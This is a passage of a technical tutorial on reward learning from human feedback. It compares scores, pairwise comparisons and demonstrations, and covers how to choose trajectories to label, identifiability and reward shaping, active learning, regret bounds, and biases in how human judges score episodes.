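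White, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone choosing between two terrible trajectories can't say that both are terrible. A learner trained only on comparisons has no measure of how far its behaviour is from what the judge wants.

Comparisons have an advantage over scores when the problem is how the judge uses the scale. The judge who added 10 to every score made mud look almost harmless until the regression included an offset. Comparisons wouldn't have needed that correction, because adding 10 to both scores doesn't change which is higher. A single offset for the whole data set isn't enough if the judge becomes stricter over an afternoon, or if five judges each have their own idea of what a 7 means, but comparisons within one sitting are unaffected.

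A judge who compares trajectories doesn't have to compare every pair, of which there are 44,850 for 300 trajectories. El Asri and colleagues also argued that scoring is less work because it avoids comparing every pair. However, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) show in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that, for the same number of judgements, a sparse but well-connected set of pairs gives an error of the same order as the full set. A poor choice of pairs can make the error larger. If the trajectories form two groups and only one of the compared pairs links them, the judge's answers give little information about how the groups compare, and the bound on the error grows by a factor proportional to the number of trajectories.

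### Which is more accurate, and which is faster

Scores seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons, since you can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks, five of which had known answers. They gave each task to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong.

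| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster every time. On the other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results, workers who compared also disagreed with each other slightly less often. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so the argument from information doesn't apply to them.

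This is the best evidence for comparisons, but it covers only errors of order. A learner can also use the size of the difference between scores, so Shah and colleagues ran a second test on three of the tasks. They took five workers of each kind, estimated the quantities from their answers, and repeated this 100 times with different workers. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 with scores to 0.168. They did a little better than scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and very slightly worse for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350), but these two differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Shah and colleagues also rescaled all the estimates to run from −1 to 1, which gives the comparison method a scale that comparisons can't provide by themselves.

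Their theory says when each should win. Suppose that d items each have an unknown quality, and that the judges give n answers, spread evenly. If scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c, the best achievable squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. If comparisons have noise σ_o, the best achievable error lies between

0.0008 κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

where κ is at most 1/4, and shrinks as the qualities spread out relative to the noise. The factor d/n appears in all three expressions. So the better method for a small project is also the better method for a large one, provided there are enough answers for the theory to apply. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) has a result of the same form, in which the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

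The constants in these bounds leave a wide gap in which neither method is guaranteed to do better. Even with κ at 1/4, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if σ_c is more than about 9 times σ_o, and scores only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Most real judges will fall in between. Shah and colleagues' practical advice is more useful than the theorem. They suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

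White and colleagues found, by contrast, that people training simulated robots gave ratings faster than comparisons. Twenty people with no experience of the tasks trained a robot twice, once by rating single video clips as good or bad and once by choosing the better of two clips. The order was random, each session lasted 30 minutes, and each clip ran for one or two seconds. Participants averaged 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute.

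The two results are compatible. A comparison requires the judge to look at two things, and a score only one. Shah's workers could take in a circle or a photograph at a glance, and spent their time working out a number. White's participants had to watch video and had only two ratings to choose from. They got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.03). Comparing should therefore save time only when choosing a number takes longer than watching a second trajectory. Watching a second recording of a ten-minute task would clearly take longer than choosing a number, so scoring should be faster there.

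The evidence that White's participants trained better robots with ratings is weaker. Seven people trained a running robot (Cheetah), seven a swimming one (Swimmer) and six a hopping one (Hopper). On Cheetah, ratings did about as well as comparisons on average across all seven participants, and one participant's ratings produced a robot with a negative final return. White and colleagues report better results for ratings on Cheetah and Swimmer when they keep only the top three participants, but selecting people by their results is a poor way to compare methods with seven people per task. One of the researchers also did better with ratings, in a single run per task. The goal for Hopper was a backflip, which had no true reward to check against, and the researchers themselves judged that the best flip trained with ratings looked better.

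Ratings had a clearer advantage in the questionnaires. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally. They had only two ratings to choose from, so the results don't show how people would cope with a scale from 0 to 100, which Shah's workers struggled to use.

### Direct tests of the learned rewards

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fitted neural-network rewards to six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained a policy on each reward in ten environments, mostly robot locomotion and driving. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The best results mostly came from descriptive feedback, which attaches a value to a cluster of similar states and actions. They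 admit that this feedback would be hard to collect from people. Adding noise noticeably worsened the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons.

This result undermines the idea that comparisons are inherently better than ratings for learning a reward. It doesn't show which to ask a person for, because Metz and colleagues derived both from the same returns, with noise from the same source. Shah found that people are noisier when they give numbers than when they compare, and the simulation doesn't include that difference.

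Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used both scores and comparisons of the same pairs of answers from a language model. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers.

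| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons even on a test made up entirely of comparisons. Most of the difference disappears once the comparisons include how much better one answer is, so plain comparisons seem to do worse mainly because they leave this out. The gaps are small, however, and Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely a learned reward tracks the true one and how well the resulting policy performs.

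When two answers in the same data had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the ratings miss some preferences. Wang and colleagues also tried turning ratings into comparisons, but the results were lacklustre for training, much as Shah's experiments would predict. The annotators' direct comparisons looked more reliable than their helpfulness ratings, with an agreement of 0.878 against 0.791 (1 is perfect). However, agreement on the comparisons was 0.489 before Wang and colleagues dropped outlying judgements and discarded the pairs on which annotators were split.

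The best model in the table used both kinds of data, ratings first and then comparisons. White and colleagues had suggested the same order for robots, because ratings quickly give the learner an overall picture, and comparisons can then refine it by separating trajectories with the same rating.

### When to ask for each

Demonstrations are the right choice when someone can do the task well in most situations and their mistakes are scattered. They are also a strong choice when there are few trajectories and many features, because there are then too many weights to estimate from scores. If each demonstrator is poor overall but good at something different, Kim and colleagues' bounds are worth trying, provided somebody can say fairly accurately how poor each one is.

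Scores work well when the archived trajectories vary in quality and the expert can keep to one scale. They are most valuable when quality varies widely, when each trajectory takes a long time to watch, or when the policy will have to make trade-offs that depend on how much worse one outcome is than another.

Comparisons are safer than scores when the judge can tell better from worse but can't score consistently, or when several judges use the scale differently. They also suit trajectories that are quick to view and close in quality. Asking how much better the preferred trajectory is adds little work and recovers some of the information that a plain comparison leaves out.

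When it isn't obvious which case applies, a quick pilot can help. True returns are rarely available to check against, but the judge can score and compare the same few dozen trajectories on two different days. If the order of the trajectories changes more often with scores than with comparisons, that is a reason to use comparisons. If the order changes only among trajectories with almost equal scores, the judge can score everything and then compare those trajectories.

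## Which trajectories to have scored

The choice of trajectories matters even when the judge scores perfectly. If the trajectories are too alike, their exact scores can leave the reward function almost completely undetermined.

### How different the trajectories must be

Suppose the walker takes three new walks and the judge scores each one at its exact return under the true weights, 2 for road and −3 for mud.

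| Walk | Road squares | Mud squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Every walk crosses two road squares for each mud square, so the three scores give only one equation, 2a + b = 1, where a and b are again the unknown rewards for road and mud. Any weights a = 0.4 + t and b = 0.2 − 2t satisfy it, and t = 1.6 gives the true weights. When many weights fit equally well, common least-squares software returns the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2.

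These weights fit every score exactly, but they give mud a positive reward. Suppose the learner can take a dry walk of 4 road squares, or the same walk with 2 squares of mud added. The fitted returns are 1.6 for the dry walk and 2 for the muddy one, so the learner chooses the muddy walk, even though its true return is 2 and the dry walk's is 8.

Testing the fitted weights on another walk from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake. They correctly predict a score of 4 for a walk with 8 road squares and 4 mud squares. A score for the dry walk does reveal it, because 4a = 8 gives a = 2, and then b = −3.

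Burchfiel and colleagues note that k features require k linearly independent rows in the matrix M, meaning that none of these rows is a weighted sum of the others. Having many trajectories does not guarantee this, because 300 repeats of one route contribute only one independent row. If the regression also has to learn the judge's zero point, this offset adds one more unknown, and the walks must differ in length. When every walk is six squares long, adding 1 to both weights and subtracting 6 from the offset changes no predicted score.

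The learner can sometimes manage with fewer independent rows. Exact scores determine the return of any trajectory whose features are a linear combination of the rows, even if the individual reward weights remain unknown. For example, if every bridge has a toll booth, the learner can't work out the separate rewards for bridges and booths from the scores, but it doesn't need to until it encounters a bridge without a booth.

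When rows are only just independent, small mistakes by the judge can cause large errors in the weights. Suppose two walks have features (7, 3) and (5, 2) and true returns of 5 and 4. Exact scores would give the right weights, 2 and −3, but if the judge scores the second walk 4.5, the weights become 3.5 and −6.5. With one walk of 6 road squares and another of 6 mud squares, the same half-point mistake would change one weight by less than 0.1. Trajectories that differ sharply in their features are therefore worth looking for.

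### More features than trajectories

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which features matter, and it is tempting to include thousands of them. Burchfiel and colleagues did this in one experiment, with about 63,000 image features and at most 30 scored trajectories. They used the lasso, a form of regression that minimises

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_k|)

The penalty tends to set most weights to exactly zero, and the constant λ controls its strength. Burchfiel and colleagues set λ to 0.001 by hand, though they say it may generally need cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data.

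When λ is very small and some weights fit perfectly, the lasso gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. For walks D, E and F, that is 0.5 for road and 0 for mud. This improves on the minimum-norm fit, but mud now has no effect on the learned reward. The lasso is designed for cases where only a few features matter, and here both do.

The result also depends on the units. Road gets all the credit only because the walks contain twice as much of it. If mud is measured in quarter-squares, its values become 8, 4 and 12, and the lasso gives all the credit to mud, at 0.25 per quarter-square or 1 per square. The usual precaution is to rescale every feature to the same spread first, but here that makes the two columns identical, so the lasso does not favour either one.

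Even when few features matter, the lasso can pick the wrong ones. Suppose we add a third feature, grass, and the true weights for road, mud and grass are (0, −3, 0). The judge scores two walks without error.

| Features of the two walks | Scores | Lasso weights | Minimum-norm weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2) | −6, −9 | (0, −3, 0) | (−0.14, −2.02, −1.40) |
| (4, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 3) | −6, −3 | (−1.67, 0, 0.67) | (−1.23, −0.79, 0.49) |

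With the first pair, the lasso recovers the true weights, while the minimum-norm fit assigns much of the penalty to grass. With the second pair, the lasso gives mud zero weight, penalises road and rewards grass. It selects these weights because their absolute values add up to 2.33 instead of 3.

The two pairs differ in how the weights can change without affecting either score. For the first pair, they can change only by multiples of (1, −7, 10). Each step in that direction takes at most 7 off the penalty for mud and adds 11 for road and grass, so moving away from the true weights always raises the total penalty. For the second pair, the direction is (5, −9, −2). A step can take 9 off the penalty for mud and adds only 7 for the other two, so moving away from the true weights can lower the total. The lasso therefore reduces the number of trajectories needed, but those trajectories must still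 separate the features that matter from the ones that don't.

### What no set of trajectories can settle

Suppose the judge has scored every possible trajectory exactly. Some different reward functions still fit. To construct one, choose any number Φ(s) for each state, known as its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This change is called potential-based shaping. Over n steps it alters the return by

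Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trajectory continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero. If it reaches a terminal state, the potential there is zero by convention. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so if the potential is zero at every starting state, no return changes at all.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a bridge has a potential of 5, with zero everywhere else. The walker gains 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge and loses 5 for stepping off. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5, which cancels the gain.

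Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the returns of all possible trajectories from the starting states determine the reward, except for shaping with zero potential at those states and arbitrary changes to the reward on transitions that no trajectory can reach.

The proof considers two rewards that give every full trajectory the same return, and any route from a starting state to some state s. Each continuation of this route completes a full trajectory, so the difference between the two rewards' returns on the continuation must cancel the difference on the route. Since the route is fixed, the difference is the same for every continuation from s. It therefore depends only on s and serves as the potential Φ(s).

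This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same environment and discount factor. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

A learned reward function that fits the scores can still do harm in a new environment. Suppose every walk begins on a start square and then passes through a left or a right gate, with no discounting. The true rewards are 0 for the start, 1 for the left gate and −1 for the right. A learner could instead assign them 5, −4 and −6, which give the same returns of 1 for walks through the left gate and −1 for walks through the right. A new map adds a gap in the hedge with a reward of 0. The left gate is still the best choice under the true rewards, but under the learned rewards a walk through the gap returns 5 and one through the left gate returns 1. The old map had no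 move from the start to the gap, so no score could constrain that move's reward.

With linear rewards, this ambiguity makes M rank-deficient. In the example, the two gate features always add up to the start feature, so the three columns of M have rank at most 2, however many walks the judge scores. Varying where trajectories begin and end fixes this, because the potential has to be zero at every starting state and, by the formula above, at every state where a scored trajectory stops early. A walk that stops on the start square would reveal that square's reward directly. Skalse and colleagues show that if the data include the returns of all trajectory fragments, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined.

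If the judge's zero point is unknown, the potential can take any value at the starting states, as long as it is the same at all of them. Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity when a judge whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model makes unlimited comparisons of full trajectories.

Scores can be more informative than demonstrations when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a step on ice leads to either of two banks with equal probability, and the reward for the step depends on which bank the walker reaches. The optimal policy depends only on the average of the two rewards, so demonstrations can't show how they differ. If the probabilities change, the reward learned from demonstrations could be badly wrong for that step. A judge who scores individual trajectories sees which bank the walker reached, so the scores can distinguish the two rewards. Scores lose this advantage if rewards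 depend only on the current state and action, because the step then has the same reward whichever bank the walker reaches.

### Random policies and old logs

The easiest way to generate new trajectories is with a random policy. In some of their experiments, Burchfiel and colleagues chose the starting state and every action at random. This needs no prior idea of the reward, and the varied starting points reduce the shaping ambiguity. But a random policy that must make 20 correct two-way choices to reach a goal succeeds about once in a million attempts, so the features near the goal may never appear in the data. Long random walks can also have similar features, because each covers roughly the average mix of terrain.

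Existing logs may contain more purposeful behaviour. Ren (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studies learners that have only a log with one score per trajectory and can't try anything out. With n trajectories of H steps, the learned policy's shortfall from optimal is at most of order

H²√(C/n)

where C is larger when the log covers the optimal policy's behaviour less well. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible in general. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many trajectories, and doubling the length of the task takes sixteen times as many for the same guarantee.

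Coverage matters less if the reward is linear and the learner knows the dynamics. Scores for the dry walk and walk D determine the return of the clean route even though neither walk follows it.

A log may hold far more trajectories than the judge has time to score. For linear regression there is a simple way to choose among them. Let A = MᵀM + λI, where I is the identity matrix and the small constant λ ensures that A has an inverse. The uncertainty about the return of a trajectory with features ψ is then proportional to

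√(ψᵀA⁻¹ψ)

After walks D, E and F, with λ = 1, this is 0.53 for another copy of walk D and 1.84 for the dry walk, so the dry walk should be scored next. The formula uses only the features, so we can use it to choose a whole batch before the judge scores anything, by adding one trajectory at a time and updating A.

### Selecting by disagreement

Neural-network rewards have no equally simple formula. A common substitute is to fit several models to the same scores and ask the judge to score the trajectories on which their predictions differ most. For example, the weights (2, −3), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) all fit walks D, E and F perfectly. All three predict a score of 2 for walk D, but they predict 8, 1.6 and 2 for the dry walk, so scoring the dry walk would rule out at least two of them.

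This works only if the models resolve ambiguity differently. If someone resamples the three walks and takes the minimum-norm fit each time, every model has weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so they all make the same wrong prediction about the dry walk. Training networks from different random starting points adds some variety, but agreement between them is still weak evidence that the prediction is right.

Daniel and colleagues used a single Gaussian process, a model that estimates its own uncertainty. For each attempt, it predicts a mean score and a standard deviation that grows as the outcome features become less like those the expert has already rated. After each round of attempts by the robot, the method works as follows.

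1. An acquisition function, which measures how useful a rating would be, picks the most promising outcome from the attempts so far.
2. If the expert has already rated that outcome, the questions stop for this round.
3. They also stop if the model's standard deviation is small compared with the noise in the expert's ratings, since another rating would then add little.
4. Otherwise the robot repeats the attempt, the expert rates it, the model updates, and the process returns to the first step.

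One acquisition function is the probability that an outcome beats the best rated so far, and another is the expected size of the improvement. Suppose the best outcome so far scored 8. A safe candidate has a predicted score of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and a speculative candidate has a predicted score of 5 with a standard deviation of 4. Their probabilities of improvement are fairly close, at 16% and 23%, but their expected improvements are 0.08 and 0.52, which strongly favour the speculative candidate.

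The method chooses only among outcomes that the robot has already produced because, as Daniel and colleagues explain, the robot doesn't know which movements would lead to a requested outcome, or whether the outcome is physically possible. Their acquisition functions also concentrate the ratings on promising behaviour. This saves the expert's time if the aim is a good policy for one task, but the model's estimates of how bad the other outcomes are stay imprecise. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added expected policy divergence, a criterion that favours ratings likely to change the policy, and tested it on a real robot learning to swing up a pendulum.

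### Choosing trajectories while learning to act

A learner that generates its own trajectories can get stuck if it trusts its current reward. After walks D, E and F, the minimum-norm weights predict a higher score for the dry walk if mud is added. The learner therefore produces walk D again, the judge gives it 2 as predicted, and the fit doesn't change, so the learner repeats this walk forever. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods which first fit a reward and then use that fit to explore can get stuck in this way, in the worst case no matter how many attempts they make.

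Efroni and colleagues avoid the trap by taking the uncertainty of the fitted reward into account. Let r̂ be the list of estimated rewards for each state and action, and d_π the expected number of times that policy π takes each action in each state. Their optimistic algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

r̂·d_π + l√(d_πᵀA⁻¹d_π)

The first term is the estimated return, and the second is the uncertainty measure from above multiplied by a constant l. In the walker example, the regularised estimate is 1.58 for the dry walk and 1.97 for walk D. The uncertainties are 1.84 and 0.53, so any l above about 0.3 makes the learner try the dry walk. The judge then gives it 8, which corrects the mistake about mud.

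Planning is difficult because the uncertainty term makes the objective convex, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Efroni and colleagues therefore propose Thompson sampling. Before each attempt, the learner adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise in the directions that past trajectories cover poorly, and then solves an ordinary planning problem. If the dynamics are also unknown, it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

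The table gives their bounds on regret over K attempts of H steps, with S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Dynamics | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Known | SAH√K |
| Thompson sampling | Known | (SA)^(3/2) H√K |
| Thompson sampling with bonus | Unknown | S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K |

With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the optimistic bound guarantees an average shortfall below 1 after about 16 million attempts. Thompson sampling with known dynamics needs 6.4 billion for the same guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and real tasks may need far fewer attempts, so they don't help in planning a human judge's workload. Most of the attempts go to learning a separate reward for each of the 400 combinations of state and action. With 10 features instead, the rate of d√(HK) from Liu and colleagues gives about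 1,000 attempts.

Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, improved these bounds in a harder setting, where the rewards can change between attempts. With known dynamics, their regret is of order H²√(SAK), which matches a lower bound they prove, if SA is at least H². With unknown dynamics, it is H³S√(AK). When both are stated in the same terms, Efroni and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of SA√H, or about 1,265 in the example.

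This method compares actions directly by total score. The total includes rewards from before the choice, but these don't depend on the action the agent takes now, so on average they add the same amount to every action in that state. The method can therefore identify the better action without working out the reward for each step. But it learns only a policy, with no reward function to reuse elsewhere.

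Chen and colleagues instead fit the reward and the value of each action together, and favour combinations that predict a high return. Their method applies to very large state spaces and doesn't need a linear reward. The number of attempts needed to get within ε of optimal grows in proportion to H³/ε², to the complexity of the candidate functions, and to a measure of how much behaviour can differ between policies.

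They also found an exception to the rule that scoring every step helps little: a family of two-step tasks whose reward is a linear function of d features passed through a nonlinear curve. About d²/ε² attempts are enough when each step is scored, but the number needed grows exponentially with d when only the total is scored. Linear rewards don't have this problem, since their regret bounds grow only polynomially.

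### Producing trajectories with chosen features

A learner that can identify which features its data lack could try to produce a trajectory that supplies them. Burchfiel and colleagues find this idea compelling when few trajectories are available, but they also state a theorem that seems to rule it out: finding a policy whose feature expectations equal a chosen target, μ(π) = x, is strongly NP-hard. If the theorem is correct, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, even when all the numbers involved are small.

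The proof works only for deterministic policies. Burchfiel and colleagues allow a policy to choose actions at random, and for such policies the problem is easy.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables, any of which may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. The proof turns the formula into a decision process with one feature per variable.

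1. Chance picks one of the clauses, all with equal probability.
2. The policy picks an entry in that clause. A plain variable adds −1 to its feature, and a negated one adds +1.
3. The process moves to a state belonging to that variable, where the policy picks "true", which adds +1, or "false", which adds −1.
4. The target is an expected total of zero for every feature.

A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in a variable's state, so it assigns the variable a truth value. If the choice is "true", every visit adds 1, and the total is zero only if every visit also added −1 from an unnegated variable. Each clause that relied on the variable therefore has a true entry. The same holds for "false" and negated variables, so if a policy reaches the target, its truth values satisfy the formula.

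This link does not hold for randomised policies. For example, no truth value satisfies a formula whose first clause is x repeated three times and whose second is "not x" repeated three times. Half of the attempts arrive at the state for x with −1 and half with +1. If the policy then picks "true" half the time, the expected total is zero, so the policy reaches the target even though the formula has no solution. More generally, if a fraction p of the visits to a variable's state come from plain entries, picking "true" with probability p always makes the expected total zero. Every formula therefore has a randomised policy that reaches the target, so finding one does not help solve 3-SAT.

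In fact, linear programming can find such a policy for any target within reach. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Kim and colleagues use a rescaled version of this quantity, the occupancy measure, in their own method. The unknown numbers d(s, a) must be non-negative and satisfy

Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′

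Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) φ(s) = x

where μ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The first line states that visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The second sets the feature expectations to the target. Any solution gives a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Everything is linear in the unknowns, so standard algorithms either find a solution in polynomial time or show that none exists.

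For the walker, the clean route has features (6, 0) and the muddy route (4, 2). Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives (5, 1) on average, which no deterministic choice between them does. But the judge scores single walks, and the coin-tossing walker never produces one with features (5, 1). Finding a single trajectory with exactly the right features can still be hard. If a walker passes a row of coin piles and must take or leave each one whole, choosing piles that add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-hard.

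However, the learner only needs a row that is independent of the ones it has, not an exact match, and it can find one by ordinary planning. It first chooses non-zero weights u for which every scored trajectory has u·ψ = 0. For walks D, E and F, u = (1, −2) works. It then uses u as the reward and looks for the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. Any trajectory with a non-zero return is independent of those already scored. Here the clean route has a return of 6, so having the judge score it completes the set.

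If the dynamics are deterministic and both the highest and lowest returns are zero from every starting state, scoring more trajectories cannot resolve that direction. The remaining ambiguity comes from reward shaping and does not affect the optimal policy in that environment.

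## Getting usable scores from a judge

Well-chosen trajectories are only useful if the judge's scores reflect their returns. Burchfiel and colleagues name inconsistency, bias and rounding as sources of error in the scores. El Asri and colleagues assume that errors average to zero, which is roughly true of inconsistency but not of bias. If a judge makes the same mistake on every trajectory, collecting more scores makes the reward estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mistake.

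### What the judge has to see

A judge needs to see the consequences that matter, but doesn't need to be good at the task. Suppose a cook skips washing the salad, and a diner enjoys the meal, gives it top marks and falls ill the next day, too late to affect the score. If washing also delays the meal and diners dislike waiting, the fitted reward for washing will be negative. Asking more diners won't help, because they all give their scores too early.

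This error is hard to spot in the data because the scores can fit the recorded features perfectly. It is safer to list the consequences that matter beforehand and check that the judge can see each one before scoring. Waiting a day, adding a second camera or showing a damage reading next to the video may be enough.

A program that stands in for the judge can have the same problem. In 2016 El Asri and colleagues had people rate their conversations with an appointment-booking system from 1 to 10, and fitted a model to predict the ratings. The model scored new dialogues from four quantities: the number of turns, the number of times speech recognition failed, the average recognition confidence and whether the task succeeded. If users also disliked rude replies, the model could penalise them only through their effect on those four quantities.

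### Where the judge puts zero

In an earlier example, a judge who added 10 to every score made mud look almost harmless. When the only reward is a penalty per step, the same habit can reverse the sign of the learned penalty. Suppose each step has a true reward of −1, γ is 1, and the judge adds 10 to every score to avoid negative marks.

| Steps | True return | Score given | Fit without intercept | Fit with intercept |
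|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 6 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 6 | −6 | 4 | 6.9 | 4 |

Without an intercept, least squares gives a reward per step of

(2×8 + 4×6 + 6×4) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 64/56 ≈ 1.14

A fit without an intercept has to predict a score of 0 for a walk with no steps, so it can only produce positive scores by rewarding steps. An agent trained on this reward takes unnecessary steps, because each one adds 1.14 to its total reward. Adding an intercept makes the fit exact, with a reward of −1 per step and an offset of 10.

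The offset must stay out of the reward function because it belongs to the judge's scale. Adding it to each step's reward would give +9 a step and make the dawdling worse.

A trend in the errors is one sign of a missing intercept. Without the intercept, the judge's score is 5.7 above the prediction for the shortest walk and 2.9 below it for the longest. A positive reward for something everyone considers undesirable is another warning sign.

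An intercept is enough if the judge adds the same amount to every score, the data can separate that amount from the other weights, and a point represents the same amount of return everywhere on the scale. The second condition fails when all the walks have the same length. The third often fails at the ends of the scale. Suppose the judge also scores a 20-step walk that should get −10, but the scale stops at 0. The fit with an intercept now gives −0.4 per step, so the agent will accept detours that are far too long. Scores that pile up at 0 or 10 indicate this problem. The judge can avoid it by using negative scores, or by watching some of the best and worst trajectories first and leaving room for them on the scale.

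### Scores that aren't sums

An intercept also can't help if the judge scores the quality of a typical step instead of the total. Every step in the three walks has a reward of −1, so this judge gives each walk −1 + 10 = 9. The fit with an intercept then estimates the reward per step as zero. No other regression can recover the true reward, because it affects all the scores equally.

There is good evidence that people judge episodes in roughly this way. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

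An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which the same paper describes, is closer to scoring trajectories. Participants saw a list of another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged the whole episode. The worst and final ratings together explained 94% of the variance in their judgements, and duration added only 3 percentage points. Participants judged the sequence 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Doctors and nurses showed the same pattern when they judged their patients' discomfort during a colonoscopy.

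Regression would turn this habit into a harmful reward. Suppose a judge reports the average of the worst and the last rating, which is 8 for the sequence 2-5-8 and 6 for 2-5-8-4. The second sequence only adds five minutes at level 4, so a fit with one feature per level would assign those five minutes a discomfort of −2. An agent trained on this reward would add a period of moderate pain to every procedure and prolong it as long as possible.

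It is less clear how often this happens outside such experiments. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall evaluation of it. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, and Scharbert (2025) notes that some studies find no peak or end effect after controlling for the average. The peak and end may also matter less in the dull recordings that most judges watch. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of ordinary days in which the average feeling, weighted by duration, was the best predictor and endings hardly mattered.

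The finding that people neglect the total seems more robust than the peak-end rule. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the peak, end and average of people's ratings during a demanding mental task all predicted how they remembered it, but the total did not. When all trajectories have the same length, the average is the total divided by a constant, so a judge who averages doesn't distort the comparison between road and mud. Averaging becomes a problem when lengths vary and the learner has to decide whether to carry on or stop.

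One way to test whether a judge neglects duration is to append a mildly bad stretch to a recording and mix both versions in with the other trajectories. A judge who adds up rewards must give the longer version a lower score. A judge who doesn't score it lower may still be taking duration into account. *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000) gives the example of someone who adds up the discomfort in each minute and then adds the change at the end. This person rates the discomfort of 2-5-8 at 15 + 3 = 18 and that of 2-5-8-4 at 19 − 4 = 15, and so prefers the longer episode despite counting every minute. Trajectories of constant quality and different lengths can distinguish this way of scoring from neglect of duration.

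The wording of the question can reduce the problem. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that ignoring duration is often a sensible way to answer. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, a description of a typical day is more useful than a total, because your colleague may stay for a different length of time. They played people annoying sounds lasting 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and asked for evaluations in four ways:

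- a plain rating of how annoying the sound was
- the payment the person would want for hearing it again
- a rating relative to a standard sound
- a choice between hearing it again and hearing the standard sound

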